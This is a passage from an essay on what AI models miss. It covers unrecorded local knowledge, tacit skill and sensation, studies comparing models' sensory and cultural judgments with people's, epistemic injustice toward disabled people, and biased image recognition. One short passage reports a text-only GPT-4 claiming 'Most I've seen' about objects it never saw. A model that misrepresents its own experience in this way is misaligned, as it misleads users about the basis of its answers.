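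The study shows how much people rely on ChatGPT for such questions, but not what they did before. A question about repairing a spreadsheet, for example, would never have gone to a village elder. To test the claim, researchers could compare villages that have a farming chatbot with similar villages that don't, and count how often people consult experienced neighbours. Dennison offers no evidence of that kind. The 2 billion people who are offline can't use a chatbot themselves, so any effect on them would have to come through officials, teachers or younger relatives who do. Dennison mentions one such route, a project by Khan Academy and the government of Karnataka, Bengaluru's state, to bring an AI tutor into schools and colleges. He doubts that the tutor will teach what the Neerugantis know.

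The old textbooks probably didn't teach what the Neerugantis knew either. Libraries have always lacked unwritten knowledge, and the Neerugantis lost their role to dams and boreholes decades before chatbots existed. Dennison accepts that AI is not the root cause and says that it speeds up an older process. He argues that chatbots differ from libraries because a reader who finds no book on the Neerugantis can see the gap and may go and ask somebody. A chatbot is likely to produce a fluent, sensible answer about managing lakes in general, which may give no sign that a more local answer exists. This is a plausible reason to expect chatbots to hide gaps that were visible in libraries, although a chatbot could avoid much of the problem by stating how little information it has about a particular lake.

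Some unwritten knowledge is wrong, and some is dangerous. Dennison's father had a tumour on his tongue that appeared to be malignant. Doctors recommended surgery, but he secretly took a herbal remedy from a practitioner of Siddha, a traditional medicine of Tamil Nadu. After several months, the tumour disappeared. Dennison finds it hard to believe that the remedy was responsible. The tumour may not have been malignant, and nobody can know what would have happened without the herbs. If a chatbot recommended herbs over surgery because of such stories, people could die.

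But the process that gets knowledge into a model doesn't separate good knowledge from bad. The farming chatbot leaves out practices that nobody has tested along with those that failed. SEVA has tried to get its practices tested, but funders question their scientific legitimacy and research institutions see little reason to take part. Some institutions suggested that SEVA pay for the studies itself, which it can't afford without the funders. Suppose, as an invented figure, that only one in twenty of SEVA's 8,600 practices improved on the official advice. The chatbot's answers would still be missing 430 useful practices. Some untested practices are also safer to try than others. A farmer can try an unfamiliar way of storing seed on one sack, but a patient can't safely postpone cancer surgery to see what happens. A chatbot could report low-risk practices like the seed storage and say plainly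 that nobody has tested them.

Published knowledge can also be unsuited to a particular place. Dennison gives the example of glass office towers, which architects developed for cold, dim climates and which overheat in the tropics. This is a weaker example of missing data, though, because he cites published research from which a model can learn that glass towers overheat in Bengaluru. Builders keep choosing them for other reasons.

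The most hopeful argument against Dennison is that models carry knowledge between languages. A Tamil speaker can ask in Tamil about a drug that researchers have described only in English, and this becomes more useful as models improve at small languages. Knowledge can also move in the other direction. If someone published the Neerugantis' methods in Kannada, a model could explain them to an engineer in Jakarta who doesn't read the language. Recording a practice is therefore more valuable than it was when only local readers could use the record.

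But translation can't supply knowledge that nobody has recorded. Dennison cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, which counted 12,495 uses and found that more than 75% of them were known in only one language. If the speakers of that language switch to another without passing on what they know about plants, no other community can teach it. The study counted only uses that somebody had already documented, so a model may be able to learn many of them, but we can't tell from the study how many others went unrecorded.

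## Experience that words carry poorly

Even a complete record of what the Neeruganti elders say about their lakes would leave out some of what they know. An elder might have the skill to open a sluice by just the right amount, recognise stagnant water by its smell, and be familiar enough with one lake to know how it behaves after a storm. Skill, sensation and familiarity are each hard to put into words for a different reason, and a machine could acquire one without the others. Critics of AI, however, often group all three together as "embodied" or "tacit" knowledge.

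### Skill, sensation and familiarity

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He rejected the idea that a skilled person first considers a rule and then applies it. People can choose and apply rules well or badly, so choosing and applying them also takes skill. If every skilled act needed another one before it, nobody could ever begin. People must therefore be able to do some skilled things without first considering a rule.

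Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge shows in skilled action, but its holder cannot fully put it into words. One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to the left steers left to stop the fall. For the same tilt, halving the speed requires a curve four times as tight. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

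Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle for expert systems, which depended on written rules. It is less of one for a model that learns from examples, as the wheat model did from photographs of leaves. But a book about cycling doesn't record how a rider balances and steers during even one ride.

Sensations, such as the smell of stagnant water or the pain of a toothache, are hard to describe for another reason, unrelated to skill. People describe them by comparing them with other sensations, which helps only a listener who has felt something similar.

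Familiarity with a place, a person or an animal comes from long contact. *What AI Cannot Know* (Heeg and Kadir, 2026) describes how Heeg's father learned to farm on his uncle's land in Ontario. The uncle adjusted the cattle's feed according to how they moved, ate and held their bodies. "You have to read them," he would say. Some of that was skill he could have used on any herd, but some depended on years with those animals. A vet might see nothing wrong with a cow standing at the back of the group, while the farmer knows that she is always first to the trough. The farmer could easily put that fact into words, but there are thousands like it, most never seem worth writing down, and they go out of date when the herd changes.

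Heeg and Kadir argue that putting tacit knowledge fully into words destroys its meaning, so generative AI cannot properly engage with it. To illustrate this, each asked ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) why their tomatoes were so small. Both got a list of common causes, such as irregular watering and too little sun, but neither reply included a question about where or how the tomatoes were growing. Their criticism of this omission is fair, because an adviser who doesn't know the garden should ask about it. They also point out that a beginner can't tell what "water deeply" means without seeing what it does to the soil. Their complaint that "at least six to eight hours" of sun is too low is weaker, because many gardening guides give the same minimum. Asking one question twice, with no human adviser for comparison, can't show what AI is unable to know. A photograph and two follow-up questions might have supplied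 much of the missing information.

### What Mary learns

The best-known argument that descriptions leave something out comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she learns every physical fact about colour, including which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects and what happens in the brain of someone looking at it. Jackson thought she would obviously learn something when she left the room and saw a red tomato. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

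The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that when Mary first sees red, she gains the ability to recognise it by sight, remember seeing it and imagine it, but does not learn a new fact. Similarly, someone who learns to ride a bicycle after reading all the theory of cycling can do something new, but need not have discovered any new truth about bicycles.

One objection is that people can have an experience without gaining these abilities. Someone looking at one of a thousand slightly different reds knows what that shade looks like at that moment, but may be unable to imagine it or pick it out a minute later. The philosopher Earl Conee proposed instead that Mary becomes acquainted with red, much as someone who has read everything about a city becomes acquainted with it by going there. Jackson later gave up his conclusion, though philosophers still disagree about where the argument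 goes wrong.

If Mary learns a new fact, no amount of text will supply it to a system trained on descriptions. A camera might not supply it either, because it only measures light, and Mary already knew all those measurements. The system would need to have experiences, and there is no agreed test for that. The same is true if she gains acquaintance. But if she gains abilities, engineers can try to build them. A model trained on photographs can pick out the red tomato, and an image generator can produce a picture of one, although it is debatable whether that counts as imagining red.

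Mary also knows far more than any language model, which has only what people have recorded, so a model that makes a mistake about colour may be missing an ordinary fact rather than an experience. Mary could do a lot with facts alone. Before leaving her room, she could have told anyone that a tomato is closer in colour to a fire engine than to a lime.

### Talking like a practitioner

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics himself. He used the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. In a 2006 test, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers compared their answers. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins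 was the physicist.

Collins and his colleagues also asked colour-blind people to pretend, in written conversation, that they had normal colour vision. Judges with normal vision could not reliably identify them. When people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them. Colour-blind people have spent their lives hearing others talk about colour, whereas most other people have heard little about what it is like to be colour-blind.

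On this evidence, a language model could learn to talk well about work it can't do, if practitioners have talked about it enough. Collins set a stricter condition. He held that interactional expertise takes long conversation with practitioners, not just reading their publications. Models learn mostly by reading, although what they read includes many conversations.

A fluent model can easily mislead people about what it has done. Most people who talk confidently about soil have worked with it, so listeners tend to assume that any confident speaker has too. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours an instruction manual was likely to have, and why. The model, which had never seen anything, began its explanation with "Most I've seen".

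### How closely models match people's senses

Researchers can measure how much a model has learned about the senses by comparing its ratings of words with people's. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for about 4,400 words and four models from 2023. Seven of the rating scales were general, such as how pleasant or how abstract a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word names through a particular sense, and five measured how much they use a particular part of the body. ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked how human beings experience each thing.

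People don't agree perfectly on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
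| Parts of the body (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to vision, including touch, since people can often see what they could also feel. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so the pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that images helped.

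Later models have come closer to people on such ratings, but a model can do so without any new contact with the world. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words. The correlation between its overall pattern of ratings and people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The training gave the model more numbers but no smells or textures, so a high score on this kind of test can't be evidence of sensation.

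Models can do better still at judging how alike two sensations are. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, described pairs of sensations to three GPT models in text, for example as two colour codes. The best correlations with people's judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for colour. They were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the sounds of different instruments (0.42). The consonant figure is better than it looks, because the judgments of two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46.

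The models' answers also reproduced some fine details of human perception. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together, and the models rated them the same way. When GPT-4 named colours in Russian, it separated light blue from darker blue, as Russian speakers do. It was less accurate elsewhere. In the English test, "turquoise" was its most common answer for 46 colour samples, compared with 15 for people.

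Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit from images. GPT-4 improved on the average of the other two models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, so they attributed the gains to better training on text. This need not contradict Xu and colleagues, who asked how strongly people connect a word with sight. Photographs could help a model answer that question but add little when it compares colour codes, which already specify how much red, green and blue light each colour contains.

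### Knowing without being reminded

The prompts in all these tests named a particular sense. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models mention when the prompt doesn't name one. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the replies into types, such as things people perceive, feelings, social situations and associations with other words, and compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's lists.

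No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38. The estimated correlation between two groups of people is 0.97, although a single person would probably score well below that. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. The human lists came from a German study and the models worked in English, but a second experiment based on an English study gave almost the same result. Larger models did not do reliably better.

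When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words on named qualities, the best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. On the 93 words that appeared in both tests, the models reached 78% of the human level when rating but only 32% when listing. They evidently had knowledge about feelings that they used only when prompted for it. A chatbot might therefore answer well when asked how being made redundant feels, but leave feelings out of its advice on planning redundancies.

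Some blind people show a similar gap. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the same foods into groups. Apparently, a person can know that bananas are yellow without thinking of yellow whenever someone mentions a banana.

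### What blind people know about appearance

Research has shown that people born blind understand much more about colour than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might take "yellow" to mean their texture. According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), people born blind know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

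Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. This was surprising because colour was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled colour groups in a word or two, such as "white" or "black and white", while their descriptions of shapes were long and inconsistent. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

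Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, reasoning, for example, that a pigeon must have feathers because birds do. This reasoning leads to mistakes about exceptions. Half of the blind participants, for instance, said that hippos have fur. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. But reasoning sometimes works better than looking. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while 75% of the sighted ones said that they have skin.

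Colour is harder to work out in this way, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) pointed to a simpler problem, which is that sighted people's language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals.

People can infer a manufactured object's colours from its purpose. In Hauptman and colleagues' experiment, blind people reasoned that a fairy tale book would be colourful because it has to hold a child's attention. When they estimated how many colours each of 60 objects had, their answers correlated with sighted people's at 0.59. The correlation was 0.72 between two sighted groups and about 0.5 for GPT-4. However, blind people are an imperfect stand-in for text-only models because they have touched dogs, heard birds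 and handled books, so they can connect new descriptions with a lifetime of other experience.

### Why the findings fit together

Qiu (2025) concluded that human-like concepts can emerge purely from predicting language, whereas Xu and colleagues concluded that considerable sensory and bodily experience seems essential. These results need not contradict each other, because the experiments tested different things and language conveys some of them much better than others.

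People write a lot about how sensations relate to one another. Music books explain octaves and painting manuals explain which colours are close, so a model can learn the arrangement of notes or colours without hearing or seeing any. People also write about what kinds of things exist and what they are for, which lets a model infer much about how those things look. But they rarely write about what every reader already knows from having a body, such as how much the torso moves when someone sits down. This would explain why the 2023 models did worst on the scales for parts of the body.

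All the studies measured knowledge about sensation. A model that places orange between red and yellow has learned a true fact about how people see, as Mary could have in her room. None of the studies could detect whether a model had the sensation itself, so their scores can't refute or support Jackson's argument.

### What cameras, touch and movement add

A text-only model might learn that a person should push a connector in until it clicks, while a robot can learn what happens when it pushes. Its cameras and sensors record the positions of the connector and the robot's arm, and sometimes the force on its fingers. The robot's model turns these readings into a movement, and the next readings show whether the connector went in or slipped. Training on many such recordings gives the model examples of the skill itself, which the cycling book lacked.

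A factory robot that packs 95 of every 100 car parts correctly would have know-how in Ryle's sense, because its skill would show in what it reliably does and wouldn't depend on stating a rule. That success rate might still be too low for the factory. If failures were independent, the robot would pack 20 parts in a row correctly only 36% of the time.

Suppose also that a general-purpose language model could steer a simulated body through simple tasks. This would be evidence that a model trained mainly on people's writing and photographs can learn something about movement. Its success rate would not be directly comparable with the factory robot's, because a simulation has no real objects that can slip or break. And if the model had also learned from images, as GPT-4 had, its success would not show what text alone can teach.

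Neither success would show that a machine feels anything, even if the machine is a robot holding a car part. A pressure sensor produces a number, and a program can use that number to stop a gripper before it crushes an egg, whether or not the robot feels anything. People can also have the sensation without the skill. In Heeg and Kadir's account, the uncle handed his nephew a lump of soil that was too wet for planting. The boy could feel it at once, but he still had to learn what the feeling meant for the seeds.

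For packing car parts, only the skill matters. In other cases, people want to hear from someone who has had the experience. A patient who asks whether life with constant pain gets easier may welcome a chatbot's accurate summary of what other patients have said. But someone who has lived with the pain can say the same words as testimony, which a chatbot can't honestly do unless it has felt pain too.

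To become familiar with a place, a robot would need better sensors, but it would also have to stay there and keep its memories. A robot that tended one herd for several years and kept its records might notice that a particular cow was late to the trough, and it could spot a sick cow early. Even then, Heeg and Kadir would probably not count this as knowing the herd the way the uncle did, because they hold that such knowledge includes responsibility for the animals and the land.

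## Experience that is recorded but outweighed or told by others

A model's answers may leave out an experience even when people have described it clearly online and their descriptions are in the training data. This can happen because descriptions of something else are more common, or because most writing about the experience comes from people who never had it, such as doctors writing about their patients.

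### How the most common answer crowds out the rest

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 accounts of how families decided where an ageing parent should live, 800 from country A and 200 from country B.

| Source of accounts | Parent decided alone | Family decided together |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 560 | 240 |
| Country B | 40 | 160 |
| Both | 600 | 400 |

A model that always gives the most likely answer will give everyone the same one, that the parent decides alone, even though 400 accounts describe something else. If a user mentions living in country B, the model can rely on the accounts from B, and its answer changes to the family deciding. This answer suits most people in B but now leaves out the 40 parents there who decided alone, so naming a group can correct the average while hiding differences within the group.

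Chatbots don't always choose the most likely answer, but preference training pushes them in that direction, which is one cause of low epistemic coverage.

### The people psychologists studied

Psychologists had a similar problem before language models existed. In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that the field had drawn conclusions about all human beings from an unusual minority, which they called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). According to *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), 80% of participants in psychology come from populations that make up 12% of humanity. A person from those populations is therefore about 29 times as likely to take part as anyone else.

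This matters more because people in different societies think differently. WEIRD people tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less loyal to their local groups than other people. Even susceptibility to visual illusions differs between populations.

*Psychology's WEIRD Problems* (Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, 2023) argues that recruiting more varied participants would not be enough, because psychology's theories, methods and institutions are WEIRD too. Researchers can give a questionnaire about self-reliance in every country, for instance, and still measure only what its writers thought important. Researchers who give such questionnaires to language models have the same problem.

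### Answers that resemble Americans'

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked whose psychology a language model resembles. They gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, questions from the World Values Survey on subjects such as religion, trust and politics. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

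Atari and colleagues measured how well the model's answers matched the average human answers in each country, then compared this match with an existing measure of the country's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries with both figures, the correlation was −0.70, so the match got worse as cultural distance increased. Distance accounted for about half of the variation. The match also correlated strongly with national income (0.85) and internet use (0.69), so the result doesn't isolate the effect of culture.

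In another test, the model had to choose the two most closely related items from a set such as shampoo, hair and beard. WEIRD people more often choose hair and beard, which belong to one category, while others more often choose hair and shampoo, which people use together. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", the model mostly listed personal characteristics, whereas people in less WEIRD societies more often mention family and social roles.

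### What newer models know when asked

Later models still default to Western answers. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers like those of people in Catholic Europe. But current models also contain a good deal of information about other countries' values.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) against survey results from 40 countries. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer to questions on ten subjects. They plotted the results on a standard map of cultural values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and political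 participation.

When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Guessing the centre of the map for every country would have given an error of about 0.40. When the question named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The remaining errors were smallest for Iran and largest for Thailand, with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also among the five worst, so they did not simply grow with distance from the West. A shortage of text probably does not explain the errors about Japan, which has a great deal of text online.

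The models were much worse at describing change. For ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models' estimates moved only 45–68% as far as the survey results. Values in six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases. When the question gave no year, the answers best fitted a survey that was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. A user who asks what people in India think may therefore get a present-tense description of what they thought some years ago.

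Models did less well at estimating moral values, though the models tested were older. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 countries with answers from 90,802 people. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the models, which included GPT-4o, overestimated how much people in Western countries cared about moral principles and underestimated how much people cared in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Asking in local languages did not remove the underestimate. The participants took part online and may have been more educated than their compatriots, so some of the gap may come from the sample.

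### Whether survey tests of models mean anything

People usually have opinions that don't change much when a survey reorders its answer options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize researchers for assuming the same of language models without checking. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

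Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The original test had forced the model to choose. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country worked badly too. With one prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between countries. With a prompt optimised on real answers, it was still about twice the gap between countries. Daryani and colleagues got much better results by naming a country, perhaps because they used newer models, asked for a whole distribution of answers instead of a single choice, and combined many answers into two scores. Such averages can be informative even when individual answers are erratic.

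Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models with 30 versions of the instructions to measure how much instability affects the models' positions on a cultural map. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by as much as 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. In 42% of model-question pairs, chance and wording caused more variation than the differences between models.

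That last figure is a good reason not to rank models by how Western they are, but all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map still landed in its self-expression half. They couldn't place the other two, which refused to answer some questions. One of those was AceGPT, the only model in the test built for Arabic speakers, so the ten are not a complete sample.

Some evidence doesn't depend on survey answers. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2024 study by Naous and colleagues that found models defaulted to Western cultural framing even when prompted in Arabic. *The Culture Within* (2026) examines the numbers that models use internally to represent countries. Countries with similar survey results tended to have similar representations (correlations between 0.28 and 0.54), and geography did not fully explain the link.

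Despite the objection, it therefore still holds that default answers lean Western and that models have learned real differences between countries. But one wording is not enough to establish a model's exact position. Khan and colleagues say that their work should not be taken to show that such tests are "fundamentally invalid".

The cause of the lean is less certain. Atari and colleagues blamed training text written mostly by WEIRD people. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), Qwen and the multilingual model BLOOM were indeed less WEIRD than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But Nguyen and Ahmad found that three Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese text still fell in the self-expression half. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, which may have contributed to this result.

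### Being disbelieved and lacking the words

Surveys at least ask people about their own views, but much of the written record about some groups comes from others. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker explained why this can be unjust and described two ways of wronging people as knowers.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. A doctor might dismiss a woman's report of chest pain, for example, because she has a psychiatric diagnosis. The doctor hears and understands what she says but gives it too little weight.

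Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it and has given people like them little say in forming its shared concepts. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened. She gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and her claim failed. Women who met to discuss such experiences then chose the term "sexual harassment".

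Researchers can check whether a language model's output has the effects of disbelief, though it is debatable whether a model can believe or disbelieve anyone. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reviews several studies in which models rated sentences as more negative or "toxic" merely because they mentioned disability. If a developer used such a model to filter training data, it could discard a disabled person's blog about an ordinary day. The paper also describes a test in which ChatGPT assessed two résumés that differed only in disability-related content. ChatGPT overpraised the one that mentioned disability while subtly playing down the candidate's experience.

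### Disability as other people describe it

In *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, Tali Otmani (2026) argues that designers build AI tools for an imagined "universal user" who is young, non-disabled, Western and fluent in a dominant language. As a result, automatic marking in universities can penalise students whose writing departs from school norms because of a disability. This resembles testimonial injustice if a marker discounts what a dyslexic student knows because of their spelling.

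Tali Otmani also describes a spiral in which models trained without research on disabled students produce text that leaves those students out, and later models learn from that text. Such research often appears in specialised journals that few databases index, or in forms such as case studies that training collections tend to miss. The mechanism is plausible, but the article synthesises other research and doesn't measure whether the spiral is happening or how fast. It also gives examples of AI helping disabled students, such as speech synthesis that makes courses easier to follow.

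*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a review, reports that disabled people in focus groups held by Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues in 2023 found models' output subtly offensive and reductive. It also cites disabled people who said that image generators "only care to show us the wheelchair", and others who found models' explanations of ableism (prejudice against disabled people) "cold, calculated, and condescending".

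Fricker's second kind of injustice fits that last complaint only loosely. Disabled people have the word "ableism", and models can define it. The participants objected to how the models explained it, much as someone might object to a stranger explaining their life to them, so more vocabulary would not necessarily help.

Making models more polite might not help either. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) points out that safeguards can make a model's response inoffensive, so it no longer follows the patterns in its training text. This could replace pity with relentless cheerfulness, but the story would still be an outsider's. A blind traveller who writes mainly about badly designed ticket machines might not recognise herself in either version.

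Disabled people are well placed to spot such faults. In Harry Collins's experiments, colour-blind judges usually caught people who were pretending to be colour-blind. But a tool that describes disabled people badly can still be very useful to them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* also cites blind people who called ChatGPT "the king of knowledge" and autistic workers who described a language model as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication.

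### Which population a model should reflect

One apparent remedy is to make a model's answers match those of the population it serves, but someone has to choose that population. In the invented example about ageing parents, country A supplied 80% of the accounts. If country A has only 30% of the two countries' people, counting each person equally lowers the share of parents who decide alone from 60% to 35% (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20). The most likely answer changes from the parent to the family without any new accounts, but it still leaves out a minority, now the 35% of parents who decide alone.

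National populations also leave out groups that exist in every country, such as disabled people, whose views would carry little weight in a national average. Because values change, the developer has to choose a year as well as a place.

Even a perfect match with human answers would sometimes be the wrong goal. The World Values Survey asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found that when two models, one of them GPT-4o, were asked to answer as 1,544 individual respondents from 11 countries, both gave 1 every time.

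That is a bad description of Kenyan opinion, and it would mislead a charity planning a campaign against domestic violence. But 1 is the right answer to give a man who asks a chatbot whether he may hit his wife, wherever he lives. Matching a population's opinions is a reasonable standard for a model that describes or simulates them, but a poor one for a model that gives moral advice. If someone asks where an ageing parent should live, several arrangements can be good, so a chatbot could describe more than one and ask what the family wants.

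Even a more accurate average would not show what it is like to be beaten, because the survey measures what people consider justifiable. It gives a violent husband's opinion the same weight as his wife's.

### A perspective or a stereotype

Users can also ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Ziaei tested how well this works by giving models descriptions, each about 60 words long, of real survey respondents in 12 countries. Each description gave details such as age, sex, religion and trust in others, and summarized the person's values. The models then predicted that person's answers to six questions.

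Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers to see whether the simulated people differed from one another as much as the real ones did. A ratio of 1 means the same spread, and 0 means every simulated person gives the same answer. The table shows one family of models at successive stages of training. Training for the last version started from the preference-trained one.

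| Stage of training | Correct predictions | Spread, WEIRD countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model exaggerated the differences between people about equally everywhere. Learning from example answers made the simulated people too alike, especially outside WEIRD countries, and barely improved the predictions. This unequal loss of variety appeared after the model had learned from its main body of text, so an imbalance in that text can't fully explain it. Training on survey answers improved accuracy but made the simulated people even more alike. For Nigeria, this most accurate version kept only 11% of the real spread.

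Giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of the person, would have been right 52.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Some flattening is unavoidable, because two people who fit the same short description can disagree. Ziaei estimated that the best possible single guess for each description would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The model kept 11% for Nigeria, well below that, so it was discarding differences that the descriptions supported. But a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, flattened WEIRD and other countries about equally.

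The results also depend on the instructions. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o for a range of likely answers to the question about wife-beating and then drew from that range, the answers varied again, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. Daryani and colleagues also asked for ranges, and on most measures the models' answers differed between countries about as much as the survey answers did. Models can therefore describe a country's average opinion fairly well but simulate its individual citizens poorly.

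Models predict a person's answers better when given more of that person's own testimony. Ziaei cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews about participants' lives instead of short descriptions. The models predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If a participant repeated 80% of her answers, for example, the model would get about 68% of them right. But anyone who wants to know what her life is like would learn more from the transcript than from the model's predictions.

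## Whether narrowness makes AI systems brittle

A model that has learned little about some people's lives should make more mistakes with them, so AI errors should be concentrated among the people whom the training data leave out. Several systems trained on the same narrow data should also fail on the same cases, so none can make up for another's failures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the stronger claim that coping with new situations takes a human body and upbringing, which no collection of data can replace.

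### Soap that looked like food

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six image-recognition systems, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's, on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. All six labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food, with guesses such as cheese and bread.

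The researchers examined three popular collections of training photographs and found few pictures from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia. Collectors had usually searched the web with English words, which missed pictures tagged in other languages. Items in poorer homes often looked different from those in the collections, or appeared in unexpected places, as a toothbrush does in a home with no bathroom.

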